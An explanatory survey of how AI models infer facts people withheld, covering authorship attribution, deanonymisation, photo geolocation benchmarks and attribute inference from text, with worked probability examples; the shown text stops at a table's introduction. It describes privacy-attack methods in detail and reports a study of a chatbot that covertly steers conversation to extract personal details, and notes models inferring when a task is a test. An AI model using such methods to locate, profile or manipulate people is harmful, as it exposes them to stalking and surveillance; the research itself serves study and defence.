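# How AI systems infer information that users and overseers think they withheld

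## How information left unsaid can still be recovered

In spring 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper gave 125 words of an unpublished column to Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from Anthropic, and asked it to guess the author. It named her, as she recounts in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument.

Withheld information is a fact that someone did not state and believes the model does not have. AI models infer such facts in many settings, including where someone took a photograph, how old a user is, and which real person runs a pseudonymous account. The people who build and test models also withhold information. An evaluator may not mention that a task is a test, and a developer may keep a whole subject out of the training data, but a model can sometimes infer what they withheld.

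Researchers have standard names for the most common tasks. Attribute inference is estimating a personal trait, such as age, home town or income, from material that does not state it. Authorship attribution is identifying the person or model that wrote a text. Deanonymisation is linking an anonymous or pseudonymous text, account or record to a particular person, or to another account of the same person. All three depend on cues, which are any features of the input that make some values of the withheld fact more likely than others, whether or not anyone meant to put them there.

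### Four routes to an unstated fact

When a model states something the user never told it, the fact was often already in its input, so the model didn't have to deduce it. A chat product rarely passes on just the words a user types. The harness, the software that assembles the model's input, runs its tools and carries out its actions, may add saved preferences or metadata (data about a file, message or session, such as the time, the account name, a file path or a camera's coordinates). One reader of Piper's article repeated her experiment and at first got the names of other writers, most of whom were on a list in the reader's saved preferences. Without the list, the model repeatedly answered "Kelsey Piper".

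A model can also recover withheld information from memory. Its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training and can use without search, tools or reference texts, can include the fact someone hopes to hide. Tom Chivers repeated Piper's test for Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) with a passage from his own 2019 book, and the model named him. But the book had been in print for years, so the model may have recognised the passage rather than his style. Many benchmarks have the same problem, which researchers call contamination, because their test items or answers are in the model's training data.

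A model with tools can also look up the missing fact. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) reproduces a query in which ChatGPT's "deep research" feature found the name of a person's cat in a code comment on a web page. This matters because many websites use a pet's name as a password-recovery question.

A model can infer unstated information from cues. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a forum user who complains about a nasty intersection where they always get stuck "waiting for a hook turn". The comment names no city, but GPT-4, an OpenAI model, placed the user in Melbourne because drivers there make an unusual manoeuvre called a hook turn.

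Each route needs its own remedy, because a fix for one does little about the others. If the fact was in the input, whoever runs the harness can stop the leak by removing it. If the model memorised the fact, a developer can change the training data or train the model not to repeat it, but an ordinary user can do neither. If the model looked the fact up, a developer can restrict the search tool, or a site owner can take the page down. These remedies don't prevent inference, which requires someone to remove the cues from the text or the model to decline to answer. Memorisation can expose only what was in the training data, as Staab and colleagues point out, whereas inference works on any text that someone shows the model, including text too new to be in the training data.

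In practice, AI systems combine inference with parametric knowledge and search. Inference always depends on parametric knowledge, since a model can't draw anything from the phrase "hook turn" unless it learned about the phrase in training. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that adds search. It infers a profile from someone's pseudonymous posts and then searches the web for a person who fits, at a cost of one to four dollars a profile.

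Privacy research has studied some of these routes far more than others. Mireshghallah and Li, who use a similar division (model as data store, autonomous agent, search engine or inference engine), reviewed 1,322 papers from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. Of these, 92% dealt with memorised training data or with the exposure of users' chat logs, which need not involve the model. The remaining 8% covered inference, look-up and leaks through agents. Benchmarks show a similar imbalance. *InferPriv* (2026), which tests whether the messages an assistant writes for its user contain cues to the user's sensitive traits, describes several earlier privacy benchmarks as covering only direct disclosure.

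### Inference as a change of odds

Probability theory has an exact rule for how far a cue should move a belief. This is Bayes' rule, and it is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the cue = odds before the cue × (probability of the cue if the guess is right ÷ probability of the cue if it is wrong)

To use invented numbers for the hook turn example, suppose 1 in 200 commenters on the forum lives in Melbourne, and people there mention hook turns a thousand times as often as everyone else. Before anyone reads the comment, the odds that its writer lives in Melbourne are 1 to 199. Multiplying by 1,000 raises them to about 5 to 1, or a probability of 83%. If only 1 commenter in 20,000 lived there, the same comment would give a probability of about 5%. The rule describes how well the evidence supports an answer, whether or not a language model does this calculation.

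The information needed to identify one person is easier to count in bits, each of which halves the number of candidates. There are about 8.3 billion people, and log₂(8,300,000,000) is roughly 33, so about 33 bits are enough to single out one of them. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, learning a fact that is true of a share p of people yields −log₂ p bits. A birthday without the year yields 8.5 bits, and a cue that fits one person in a hundred yields 6.6.

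Some withheld facts take far fewer than 33 bits to recover. Whether a task is a test or real work is a yes-or-no question, so the answer contains at most one bit. If both are equally likely at first, a single cue that is a hundred times more likely to appear in tests than in real use raises the probability of a test to about 99%.

Bits from several cues can be added together only if the cues are independent, meaning that knowing one does not change the chances of another. Suppose a post shows that its writer lives in Germany, grew up speaking German and sings in a choir, and suppose for simplicity that each is true of one person in a hundred worldwide. If the three were independent, they would give 19.9 bits and leave 8,300 people who fit. But the first two are related. If four in five people living in Germany grew up speaking German, the language adds only about a third of a bit once the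 country is known.

| Cue | Share it fits if all are independent | Bits | Share it fits if language goes with country | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in Germany | 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 1 in 100 | 6.6 |
| Grew up speaking German | 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 4 in 5 | 0.3 |
| Sings in a choir | 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 1 in 100 | 6.6 |
| Together | 1 in 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 1 in 12,500 | 13.6 |
| People left | 8,300 | | 664,000 | |

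So the careless sum makes the writer look eighty times easier to find than they are. The same error can also make someone look harder to find than they are. People who live in Germany and grew up speaking Icelandic are much rarer than the two separate shares suggest. John D. Cook's *Toxic pairs, re-identification, and information theory* makes this point about nationality and religion, which usually don't identify anyone separately but can be surprisingly informative together.

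An accurate count therefore requires estimating, for each new cue, how many of the people who match the earlier cues also match this one. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) describes BRANCH, a recent method that tries to do this for ordinary prose. It has a language model pick out the disclosures in a text (a nurse, in Austin, pregnant), put them in order and identify which depend on which. The model then uses population statistics to estimate the probability of each disclosure, given those it depends on. Multiplying these probabilities together and then by the size of the population gives the expected number of people who match.

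### From census tables to phone records

Facts that seem harmless separately can identify a person when combined, and this was known before language models existed. In the United States, hospitals' discharge records used to circulate among researchers, and sometimes more widely, with names removed but postal (ZIP) code, birth date and sex left in. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney paid twenty dollars for the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave the same three items beside each voter's name. Two sexes, five ZIP codes and a hundred years of birthdays make 365,000 combinations, far more than the city's 54,805 voters, so many voters were likely to be the only one with their combination. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) used 1990 census data to estimate that the three items were likely to be unique for 87% of Americans, or 216 million out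 of 248 million. The figure was 53% with town in place of ZIP code, and 18% with county.

The famous 87% figure is probably too high. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the calculation and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle could not explain the gap for certain, but suspected the coarse way in which the 1990 census broke down ages by ZIP code. A rough check supports the lower figure. If births are spread evenly over the year, then in a group of n people of the same sex, ZIP code and year of birth, the probability that no one else shares a given member's birthday is (364/365)ⁿ⁻¹. Golle found that the median American under 50 was in a group of about 200, and for n = 200 the formula gives 58%. The day and month of birth account for most of this uniqueness, since only 0.2% of people were unique by sex, ZIP code and year of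 birth alone.

The risk of being identified also varies more than national percentages show. John D. Cook's *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* puts ZIP code, sex and birth date at 29.7 bits, assuming the three are independent, which is in theory enough to distinguish everyone in the United States. But people of similar ages often live in the same places. In Golle's data, a 19-year-old woman in College Station, Texas, a university town, shared her sex, age and ZIP code with 3,744 others. In one Chicago ZIP code that was mainly a retirement community, Sweeney found fewer than twelve residents under 65.

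Even when a person's details are unique, naming them requires a second list that includes names. Sweeney later tried this kind of matching on volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, who had put their DNA data online. According to Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013), 579 of them had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex, and Sweeney named 241 of those. The project confirmed 97% of the names, allowing for nicknames.

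Those numbers illustrate three terms needed to report a model's success. Precision is the share of the model's answers that are right, here 97%. Recall is the share of all findable cases that the model answers correctly, here about 40% if all 579 volunteers count as findable. Abstention is declining to answer because the evidence is too weak, as happened with 338 of the volunteers. Abstaining more often usually raises precision and lowers recall, so either figure alone can mislead.

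Precision also depends on how often the account's owner is on the system's list. Suppose a hypothetical system names the right person in 90% of cases where the owner is on its list, and wrongly names somebody in 5% of cases where the owner is not. Across 10,000 accounts, if half the owners are on the list, it produces 4,500 correct names and 250 wrong ones, a precision of 95%. If only 1% of the owners are on the list, the same system produces 90 correct names and 495 wrong ones, a precision of 15%. Lermen and colleagues make the same point about their own experiments, most of which assume that every account has a true match.

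The list is the candidate pool, the people or accounts an attacker searches for the right match, and a smaller pool needs fewer bits. In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without their names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Picking one subscriber out of that pool takes 19 bits. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) studied how much an outsider would need to know to do this. Their method compared every record with a few known ratings and dates, giving more weight to films that few people had rated. It accepted the best match only if it scored well above the second-best. Eight ratings were enough to single out 99% of records, even with two ratings wrong and the dates off by up to two weeks. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for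 68%.

Those percentages come from a simulation in which the researchers drew the outsider's knowledge from the Netflix records themselves. They also tried a real attack, comparing a few dozen public profiles on IMDb, a film website, with the Netflix data, and found two strong matches. They called this a proof of concept, and it gives little indication of how many subscribers an attacker could have named. It did show that a match can expose sensitive information, since one user's private ratings pointed to political and religious views that the public profile did not reveal.

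A person's movements can single them out, even in coarse data. In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye, Verleysen and colleagues (2013) studied fifteen months of mobile-phone records from 1.5 million people, with locations recorded by the hour and only as precise as the nearest antenna. Four points in time and space were enough to distinguish 95% of them. Blurring the data further helped little, because uniqueness fell roughly as the tenth root of the resolution. Making the data ten times coarser would reduce uniqueness by only about a fifth.

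Critics replied that such figures come from small datasets, and one put the share of people who could be singled out at about 1% in a dataset of some 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested this with a statistical model and estimated that four location points would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million, though the lower bound they could prove was 22%. The share also varies by place. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* reports nearly 75% for four points in phone data from Shenzhen. The 95% figure is therefore specific to one dataset, but the claim that size alone protects people looks weak.

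All of these attacks started from tables that had a column for the birth date or the film. Pseudonymous writing was mostly safe because somebody first had to read it and turn it into something a program could match, which was worth a skilled investigator's time only for important targets. Language models can now do that reading. Lermen and colleagues stress that their system relies on the same signals a good investigator would notice, but at a far lower cost.

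### The limit on what an input can reveal

There is a ceiling on all this, and it comes from a textbook theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality: no processing of data can add information about the thing the data came from. Write F for the withheld fact, T for the input, K for what the model already knows and A for its answer. If the model has only T and K to go on, then

I(F; A) ≤ I(F; T, K) = I(F; K) + I(F; T | K)

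Here I(X; Y) is the average number of bits by which knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X. The right-hand side is the information about the fact in the model's prior knowledge plus the additional information in the input. Longer reasoning can bring an answer closer to this limit but cannot raise the limit.

Without metadata, no model can identify the sender of a message that reads "Yes, thanks", because millions of people write exactly that. If a user thinks of a number at random and leaves no trace of it, no model, however capable, can infer it.

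The limit on what a model can infer about the author of an ordinary paragraph offers little reassurance, because nobody knows how high it is. Calculating it would require knowing how likely each possible author was to write those exact words. Experiments give only a lower bound, since information a model reliably extracts must have been available, but a failure may just mean that the model was not good enough. Claude Opus 4.6 credited an unpublished film review by Piper to a different writer, and a week later Opus 4.7 correctly identified her from the same text. Perhaps the newer model read the cues better, or perhaps its training had taught it more about her prose, which would raise the limit itself. Search tools raise it further, because every page an agent fetches becomes part of its input.

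The inequality also concerns averages, and the average leak can be small even when one person is fully exposed. Low Entropy's *Entropy and Privacy Analysis* gives the example of a hundred people split into a group of 99 and a group of one. Revealing which group someone belongs to gives away only 0.08 bits on average, but for the person in the group of one it gives away 6.64 bits, enough to identify them among the hundred.

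## Locating a photograph from what it shows

Phones can save the camera's coordinates in every photo file, and people who want to keep a location private often delete them before posting. The picture itself still contains evidence of the place. Placing a photo to within one kilometre would take about 25 bits of information if every spot on land were equally likely, because the Earth's land area is about 47 million times that of a circle with a one-kilometre radius. In practice it takes fewer, because people take far more photos in some places than in others.

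### From pixels to coordinates

Any recent vision-language model (one that takes images and text and answers in text) can try to locate a photograph without special training. *Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) breaks the task into steps to see which clues such models use. Its system, GeoTrace, is a set of prompts for an ordinary commercial model with web search. The model first lists clues without naming a place. The prompts suggest 20 kinds of clue, including signs, road markings, building materials, plants, terrain and sunlight. The model then settles on a country, state or province, city, neighbourhood and street in turn, using web searches to test its guesses against the clues. Before giving coordinates, it checks that all the levels agree, and it is instructed to give a less precise answer if the evidence is thin.

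In one example, the photo shows a shopping street. The model listed signs for Sephora, Blue Nile and, faintly, Pinstripes, along with flats above the shops and red kerbs that mark no-parking zones. The buildings and road markings suggested the United States. The model then used the three shops to narrow the location to Texas, then Austin, then Domain Northside, a development where all three have branches. It also named the apartment building it thought the photographer had taken the picture from.

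This account probably simplifies what happened. Three chain stores point to Texas only if one already knows of a place there that has all of them, so the model may have recognised the development first and filled in the state afterwards. Jay, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models*, warn that a model's written reasoning may leave out the features it used.

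With that caution, small man-made details seem to matter most for precise answers. Shi and colleagues found that when Google's Gemini-3-Flash placed a photo within 1 km, signs were mentioned in its reasoning in 69% of cases and small street fixtures in 66%. For coarser answers, plants and climate were each mentioned in 75% of cases. This helps anyone who wants to hide a location by editing the picture, because signs are much easier to alter than visible evidence of the climate.

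Light can give a rough latitude. Kelsey Piper wrote a long prompt for o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, that includes the rule, and Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* reprints it. If an object of height H casts a shadow of length S, the sun's elevation θ is arctan(H ÷ S). At noon, with the sun due south,

latitude = 90° − θ + δ

where δ is the latitude at which the sun stands directly overhead that day. A two-metre post with a two-metre shadow gives θ = 45°, which at an equinox (δ = 0) puts the photo at 45° north. But δ varies between −23.4° and +23.4° over the year. Without a date, the same shadow fits anywhere from about 22° to 68° north, a band more than 5,000 km deep. Jay and colleagues found that lighting and shadows were among the clues GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, mentioned least.

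Some systems can also crop and enlarge part of a picture, for instance to read a distant sign. *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground* (2026) describes one, GeoVista, which zooms in and searches the web while it reasons.

Searching online to confirm a location doesn't always help. When Shi and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini for the location without search, it placed 7.6% of photos within 1 km. Adding web search raised this to 11.1%, but slightly lowered the share within 25 km. The full GeoTrace procedure placed 17.0% within 1 km. Jay and colleagues tested Google Lens, a tool that finds similar images online. When they gave GPT-4o the top ten results for each photo, its accuracy in identifying the country fell from 80% to under 4%, perhaps because so many of the results were irrelevant.

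### Systems built for the task

Researchers were building specialized systems for locating photographs long before general models could do it. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups these systems by how they use reference data, meaning photos whose locations are already known.

Classifiers divide the map into cells and learn to choose the one where a photo was taken. Smaller cells allow more precise answers but contain fewer training photos. Retrieval systems keep a database of located photos, find the one most similar to the new photo and copy its coordinates. GeoCLIP, a variant of retrieval, represents images and coordinates in the same mathematical space, so it can search directly for the coordinates that best fit an image. Generative systems such as PLONK learn which locations tend to go with which images and use this to generate coordinates. Hybrids such as GeoRanker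 retrieve candidates from a database and then rank them with a vision-language model.

### The o3 episode of spring 2025

In spring 2025, Piper gave o3 a photo of a beach with tan sand, a grey sky and a kite, and it correctly identified the place as Marina State Beach in Monterey, California. Sceptics suggested that o3 had used hidden metadata, her internet address or earlier conversations.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, tried to rule these out. Apart from one Street View image, the photos were old personal ones that had never been online. Alexander took screenshots to strip the metadata, mirrored the images to make matching harder, and used Piper's prompt.

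| Photo | True place | o3's first answer |
|---|---|---|
| A featureless plain | Near Amistad, on the Texas–New Mexico border | The right region, about 110 miles off |
| Rocks and the flag of an imaginary country | Near Gorak Shep, Nepal | Just north-east of Gorak Shep |
| A student's room | Sonoma State University, California | A large US campus, perhaps Ohio State |
| Close-up of a lawn | Westland, Michigan | Pacific Northwest |
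| Close-up of a brown river | The Mekong in Thailand | The Ganges near Varanasi |
| The house with that lawn | Westland, Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota |

Readers who tried it themselves got mixed results, and Alexander collected them in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*. The most thorough reader tested ten photos. o3 came within about 3 km on four of them, twice after a follow-up question, but missed the others by between 230 and 10,500 km, including one from central Illinois that it placed in Japan. o3 placed another reader's mountain scene from Kyrgyzstan in Colorado, and a third reader found that it could not reliably recognise Siberian streets as Russian without a flag or some Russian text.

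The reader with ten photos concluded that o3 did best at places tourists photograph, and Alexander thought this the most useful rule of thumb. It fits Bayes' rule, since much-photographed places have a higher prior probability. One commenter argued that this explained the Nepal answer, because someone who plants a joke flag among high, bare rocks is probably near Everest. Alexander doubted this because o3's reasoning followed the actual trail, but he tested o3 on two other mountains. It recognised the upper slopes of Mount Fuji but mistook a close-up of Mount Olympus for a path in the American Midwest.

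OpenAI's o3 narrowly beat Sam Patterson, a Master-level player of GeoGuessr, a game of guessing where Street View images were taken. Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player* quotes Patterson's conclusion that o3 was not relying on coordinates in the files' metadata, which sceptics had suspected, although a web search had probably helped it in one round. The narrow win puts o3 closer to a very good human player than to a superhuman one. General models were also not reliably better than existing tools. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports that in 500 tests the investigative group Bellingcat ran that June, Google Lens beat most of the models, though OpenAI's o4-mini-high came first.

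### Measurements from 2025

More systematic tests found that models can locate photos, but unevenly. In *Mission* (2025), presented at the privacy conference PETS, Liu, Deng and colleagues prompted models to reason step by step. Their system placed 28.7% of photos within 1 km and won 85.4% of its GeoGuessr games. They still judged the ability limited because the models they studied often had low accuracy in absolute terms.

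How accurately AI models locate a photo depends on the kind of photo. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 models on four sets of images. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, placed 61% of photos within 1 km on a set chosen to resemble social media posts, but only 23% and 19% within 1 km on two sets of Flickr photos. On street-view images from around the world, only 11.6% of its answers were within 100 km. Text probably explains part of the gap, since about 85% of the social-media-like images contain some. Every score on that set is a whole percentage, which suggests that the models were tested on only about 100 of its 1,000 images and that small differences between their scores mean little.

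The UK AI Security Institute funded the project behind this comparison. The project also produced *Nowhere to Hide?*, published by the campaign group Privacy International. *Nowhere to Hide?* presents the team's performance tests alongside the risks, from stalking to police profiling, and warns that most people don't know a model can locate their photos even after they remove the GPS data.

*Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DoxBench, a benchmark that concentrates on photos where identifying the location would do the most harm. The researchers took 500 photos with iPhones in six parts of California and staged more than 100 scenes with themselves as subjects. Level 1 photos show an identifiable person away from home, Level 2 photos show a home or its immediate surroundings without an identifiable person, and Level 3 photos show an identifiable person at or near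 a home. A separate group contains reflections in car bodies and glass, prompted by a case in Japan in which a stalker worked out a singer's address from reflections in her eyes.

The prompt was "Where is it?", plus instructions for formatting the address. An answer counted as precise if it was within 1,850 feet (564 metres), the radius used in California's privacy law. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave precise answers for 19.7% of photos and GPT-5 for 17.4%, compared with 6.0% for 268 non-experts who could search the internet. Average accuracy fell by 11 percentage points from Level 1 to Level 2 and by another 3 at Level 3. It was 3.5% for reflections.

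Some low scores in DoxBench came from models that rarely answered. GPT-4o gave an address for only 13% of photos, but half of those addresses were within 400 metres. When Luo and colleagues asked it to reason about the clues before answering, it gave an address for 74% of the photos it had previously left unanswered, and was precise on 12% of them. The photos it had answered at first were clearly easier, but its low answer rate had hidden some ability to locate the rest.

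### Where 2026 models stand

The best models now approach the accuracy of expert players. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models in a copy of Street View where they could turn, zoom and walk. The test included 42 rounds from GeoGuessr world championship finals. A guess d kilometres from the true place scores about 5,000 × e^(−d/1492) points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 4,352, the score for missing by 207 km in every round, and the experts averaged 4,770, the score for missing by 70 km. The comparison is rough because the experts' figure uses the better of two finalists' guesses in each round, and the finalists had one minute and a map, whereas the models had up to 40 steps and no map.

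Walking around helped little, as Opus 4.8 scored 4,646 from a single panorama. Naming a street was much harder than naming a country. The five models that were best at naming places got the country right in 82–89% of cases and the street in 27–46%.

Many of the low scores again came from missing answers. Across all models, 46% of the scores on the championship rounds were zero, mostly because the model declined to guess or used up its steps. On the benchmark's other 80 locations, GPT-5.2 averaged 1,243 points overall but 4,324 on those it answered. Web search led some models to guess more often, and Kimi K2.5's score on the championship rounds nearly doubled. But Gemini 3.5 Flash used so many steps searching that it scored zero on all 42 rounds.

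The October 2026 results from GeoTrace are more relevant to privacy than results on Street View images, because its photos are more like the ones people post. Shi and colleagues assembled 525 ordinary outdoor photos from around the world and removed landmarks and other direct clues to the location. Gemini-3-Flash placed 25.7% within 1 km and 58.5% within 25 km, for less than 20 cents a photo. Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026) also report in *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* that models often locate casually shared photos down to the street, which may be more than the person who posted them meant to reveal.

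### Recognising who took the photo

In November 2026, Jiang and colleagues showed that the standard benchmarks partly reward a system for recognising the photographer. They checked five benchmarks for photographers (accounts that upload images) who appear in both the test and reference data. On four of the five, between 56% and 98% of test images came from such a photographer. The exception, Im2GPS3k, has 2,997 images from only 198 photographers, too few to replace the others.

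The 98% figure is for OpenStreetView-5M, which keeps test images at least 1 km from training images and never splits a continuous series of shots between the two sets. But one contributor can upload many series from different places. Even among test images at least 100 km from any training image, 87% came from a photographer who also has images in the training set.

To measure the effect, Jiang and colleagues divided the images again so that no photographer appeared in both training and test data. They call the resulting datasets WoW-PD, for "Where or Who, Photographer-Disjoint". This also made the training set smaller, so they built a control set of the same size by removing images at random. The control set changed country accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points. Separating the photographers cut accuracy by 27 points for both PLONK and simple retrieval, and by 39 for a map-cell classifier.

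Removing photographers also leaves some map cells without training images, but these gaps explain little of the drop. In cells that still had images, the losses were 25, 25 and 36 points.

The ranking changed completely. These are the six systems that led under the original split, tested on a sample of 5,000 images:

| System | How it works | Country accuracy, original split | Country accuracy, photographers separated | Change in rank (of 11) |
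|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLONK | Generates coordinates | 73.6% | 46.9% | 1 → 4 |
| GeoRanker | Retrieves and ranks | 70.8% | 47.8% | 2 → 3 |
| Nearest neighbour | Copies the closest match | 70.7% | 42.4% | 3 → 6 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | General model | 66.4% | 66.4% | 4 → 1 |
| QuadTree | Classifies map cells | 60.4% | 20.2% | 5 → 11 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | General model | 57.9% | 57.9% | 6 → 2 |

The general models' scores stayed the same because they don't use the benchmark's reference data. On YFCC4k, a set of Flickr photos, the same two models also rose to first and second once the researchers removed the test photographers' pictures from the retrieval database. GeoRanker then placed 12% of photos within 1 km of the correct location, compared with 25% when it used a control database of the same size.

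The retrieval systems were detecting something about how each person takes photos. On OpenStreetView-5M, the closest match came from the same photographer for 58% of test images, compared with the 32% expected from distance alone. The systems still favored the same photographer when a separate image-comparison model rated another photographer's picture as equally similar. The likely causes are the photographer's camera and shooting habits.

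Expert human players use similar cues. Willison (2025) quotes a competitive GeoGuessr player who can recognise some countries, such as India, from the generation of Street View camera alone. In Street View images of Senegal, Montenegro and Albania, poor stitching leaves large rifts in the sky.

A photographer's habits are a cue to location. GeoRanker beat Gemini-3.8-Flash by 6 points on YFCC4k photos whose photographer was in the database, but lost by 9 when the photographer was absent. If someone already has many public photos with known locations, a system could match a new picture to the old ones even if the new one shows nothing distinctive. The original benchmarks measure a real risk for such people.

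For everyone else, the old rankings understated the risk from general models, which anyone can use, relative to specialised systems. However, outsiders can't check whether Google's and OpenAI's own training data included photos from the same accounts.

### Where location inference fails

Indoor scenes, such as the student's room, are hard to locate, although o3 correctly dated that picture to the early 2000s. There is little systematic evidence on indoor scenes because most of these benchmarks use street views or other outdoor photos.

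Models also do worse in places with few images online. *GeoAgent* (Mukherjee, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 1,200 Street View locations in 100 cities. Five of the six had larger average errors in developing regions when they could explore, though the gap was statistically clear for only two. The pictures from developing regions were just as sharp and slightly newer, so image quality does not explain the gap. The models mistook Thai locations for Vietnamese ones 23% of the time. They got the country wrong for 67% of locations in Mozambique, and their reasoning there contained no vocabulary specific to the country. Published averages may understate this weakness because, as Jay and colleagues point out, Street View has thin coverage of Russia, China and Africa.

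Objects in a photo can mislead a model, and Patterson noticed that advertisements distracted o3 several times. Knowledge that is older or newer than the photo can also mislead it. o3 ranked the Mekong only fourth among its guesses for Alexander's photo of a brown river because upstream dams have recently made the water bluer, but the photo was from 2008. When told the year, o3 ranked the Mekong first, but the spot it chose was more than a thousand miles from the right one.

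When a model gets a location wrong, it often misses by a long way. In the GeoTrace tests, Gemini-3-Flash had a median error of 9 km but a mean of 521 km, because a minority of its answers were extremely far off. Looking around more seldom corrects a bad first guess. In Mukherjee and colleagues' tests, the first guess was off by a median of 847 km in rounds where the model eventually named the right city, and 2,341 km in rounds where it failed.

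Users may not be able to tell from the model's stated confidence that its guess is wrong. Piper warns o3 in the prompt that its first guesses are "sticky" and that it tends to imagine it has checked satellite images. With that prompt, o3 still gave a 70% probability that Alexander's old house in Michigan was in the Minneapolis–Saint Paul area. Alexander looked up the street o3 had suggested and found it uncannily like the old neighbourhood.

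## Estimating age, home town and income from ordinary text and pictures

Details that show where a photograph was taken can also suggest how old or well-off its owner is, and so can the things people write. Staab and colleagues prompted a model to infer personal traits from text, presenting the task as "a guessing game". They instructed it to reason through the person's comments step by step and then give its top three guesses for each trait, in order. Some later systems also attach a certainty score to each guess.

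Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, who study how to rewrite text to defeat such guesses, state the attacker's aim in one line:

maximise E₍ᵤ,ₜ₎ [ Σⱼ 1(ŷⱼ = yⱼ) ]

Here t is the text written by user u, yⱼ is the true value of trait j, and ŷⱼ is the model's guess. 1(ŷⱼ = yⱼ) equals 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise. The attacker wants to maximize the average number of correct traits per user. A wrong guess scores the same as a blank, so when the text contains no cues, the attacker does better to guess the most common value than to leave the trait blank. Accuracy alone therefore does not show how much a model learned from the text.

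### A worked example

Suppose someone posts this invented comment in December 2026:

"Outer circle was off again so I went the long way round on the inner, and I'd left my piece on the table. Haven't been that hungry since Primary 3, when my gran had me queuing all day at the Garden Festival."

"Piece" is a Scottish word for a sandwich, which suggests that the writer grew up in Scotland, because people often keep such words when they move away. The first sentence suggests that the writer now lives in or near Glasgow, where the Subway is a loop whose two tracks are called the outer and inner circles. Other cities have loop lines, but the word "piece" makes Glasgow more likely because few people in those cities use it to mean a sandwich.

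The memory indicates the writer's approximate age. Britain held five garden festivals between 1984 and 1992, each in a different place, and Glasgow's was in 1988. Scottish children in Primary 3 are about seven, so the writer was probably born between 1980 and 1982. This estimate depends on identifying the right city. If the festival was Liverpool's, in 1984, the writer would be four years older.

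| Trait | Best guess | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Current home | Glasgow | High |
| Age | 44 to 46 | High, if Glasgow is right |
| Place of birth | West of Scotland | Moderate |
| Sex | No answer | |
| Income | No answer | |

A comment about taking public transport and bringing lunch from home is barely evidence of a low income, because surgeons and students do both. A model that inferred a low income from it would be relying on a stereotype, even if the inference happened to be right.

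### The first large demonstration

Staab and colleagues tested nine models on 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. The researchers read the comments and labelled as many of eight traits as they could for each profile. GPT-4's first guess matched the label in 85.5% of cases, and one of its first three guesses matched in 95.2%. An age guess counted as correct if it was within five years.

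GPT-4 was also much faster and cheaper than the human labellers. Two people spent a total of 112 hours labelling, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20. The researchers therefore report that it was 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper, but they ran eight requests at a time. Running them one at a time would have taken nearly four hours, which is about 30 times faster than the labellers.

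The 85.5% figure covers only traits that a human reader had already inferred with reasonable certainty, which were 1,066 of the 4,160 possible combinations of person and trait. The comments came from forums chosen because people there tend to reveal personal details, and the labellers put about a quarter of their labels in the easiest category, which includes people who mention their master's degree. Sex, the easiest trait for GPT-4, also made up a quarter of the labels. Giving all eight traits equal weight lowers the average to 81%.

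The team also simulated a chatbot that steers a friendly conversation towards personal details without the user noticing. Across 224 conversations with simulated users, the chatbot correctly guessed location, age or sex 59% of the time.

### Repeating the test with invented people

The Reddit profiles were too sensitive to publish, so outsiders could not repeat the test on the same data. In *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) replaced them with profiles of invented people. GPT-4 wrote 300 profiles, each with eight traits and a writing style. Language-model agents then played these people in 103 simulated Reddit threads, instructed to reflect their profiles without stating the traits. The researchers reviewed all 7,823 comments by hand and marked which traits a reader could infer. Forty people asked to distinguish the comments from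 real ones were right only 51.9% of the time.

The resulting public dataset, SynthPAI, supported much the same conclusions as the real one. GPT-4 was again the most accurate model tested, at 76%. Every model scored about ten points lower than on the real data, partly because real people sometimes state their age or home town outright. SynthPAI may also make some inferences too easy. A language model generated what a person of a given age and job would say, and another model may recover those traits because it has learned the same stereotypes.

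*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) used SynthPAI to test AutoProfiler, a system of four agents. One plans, one collects posts, one looks for traits in small batches of posts, and one resolves contradictions between the guesses. Working in batches helps the system notice and combine weak cues. In one example, it treated a user's worry about fitting into a Miata, a small sports car, as a hint about their height.

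The table shows how often each trait was guessed correctly. "Simple prompt" is the method of Staab and colleagues.

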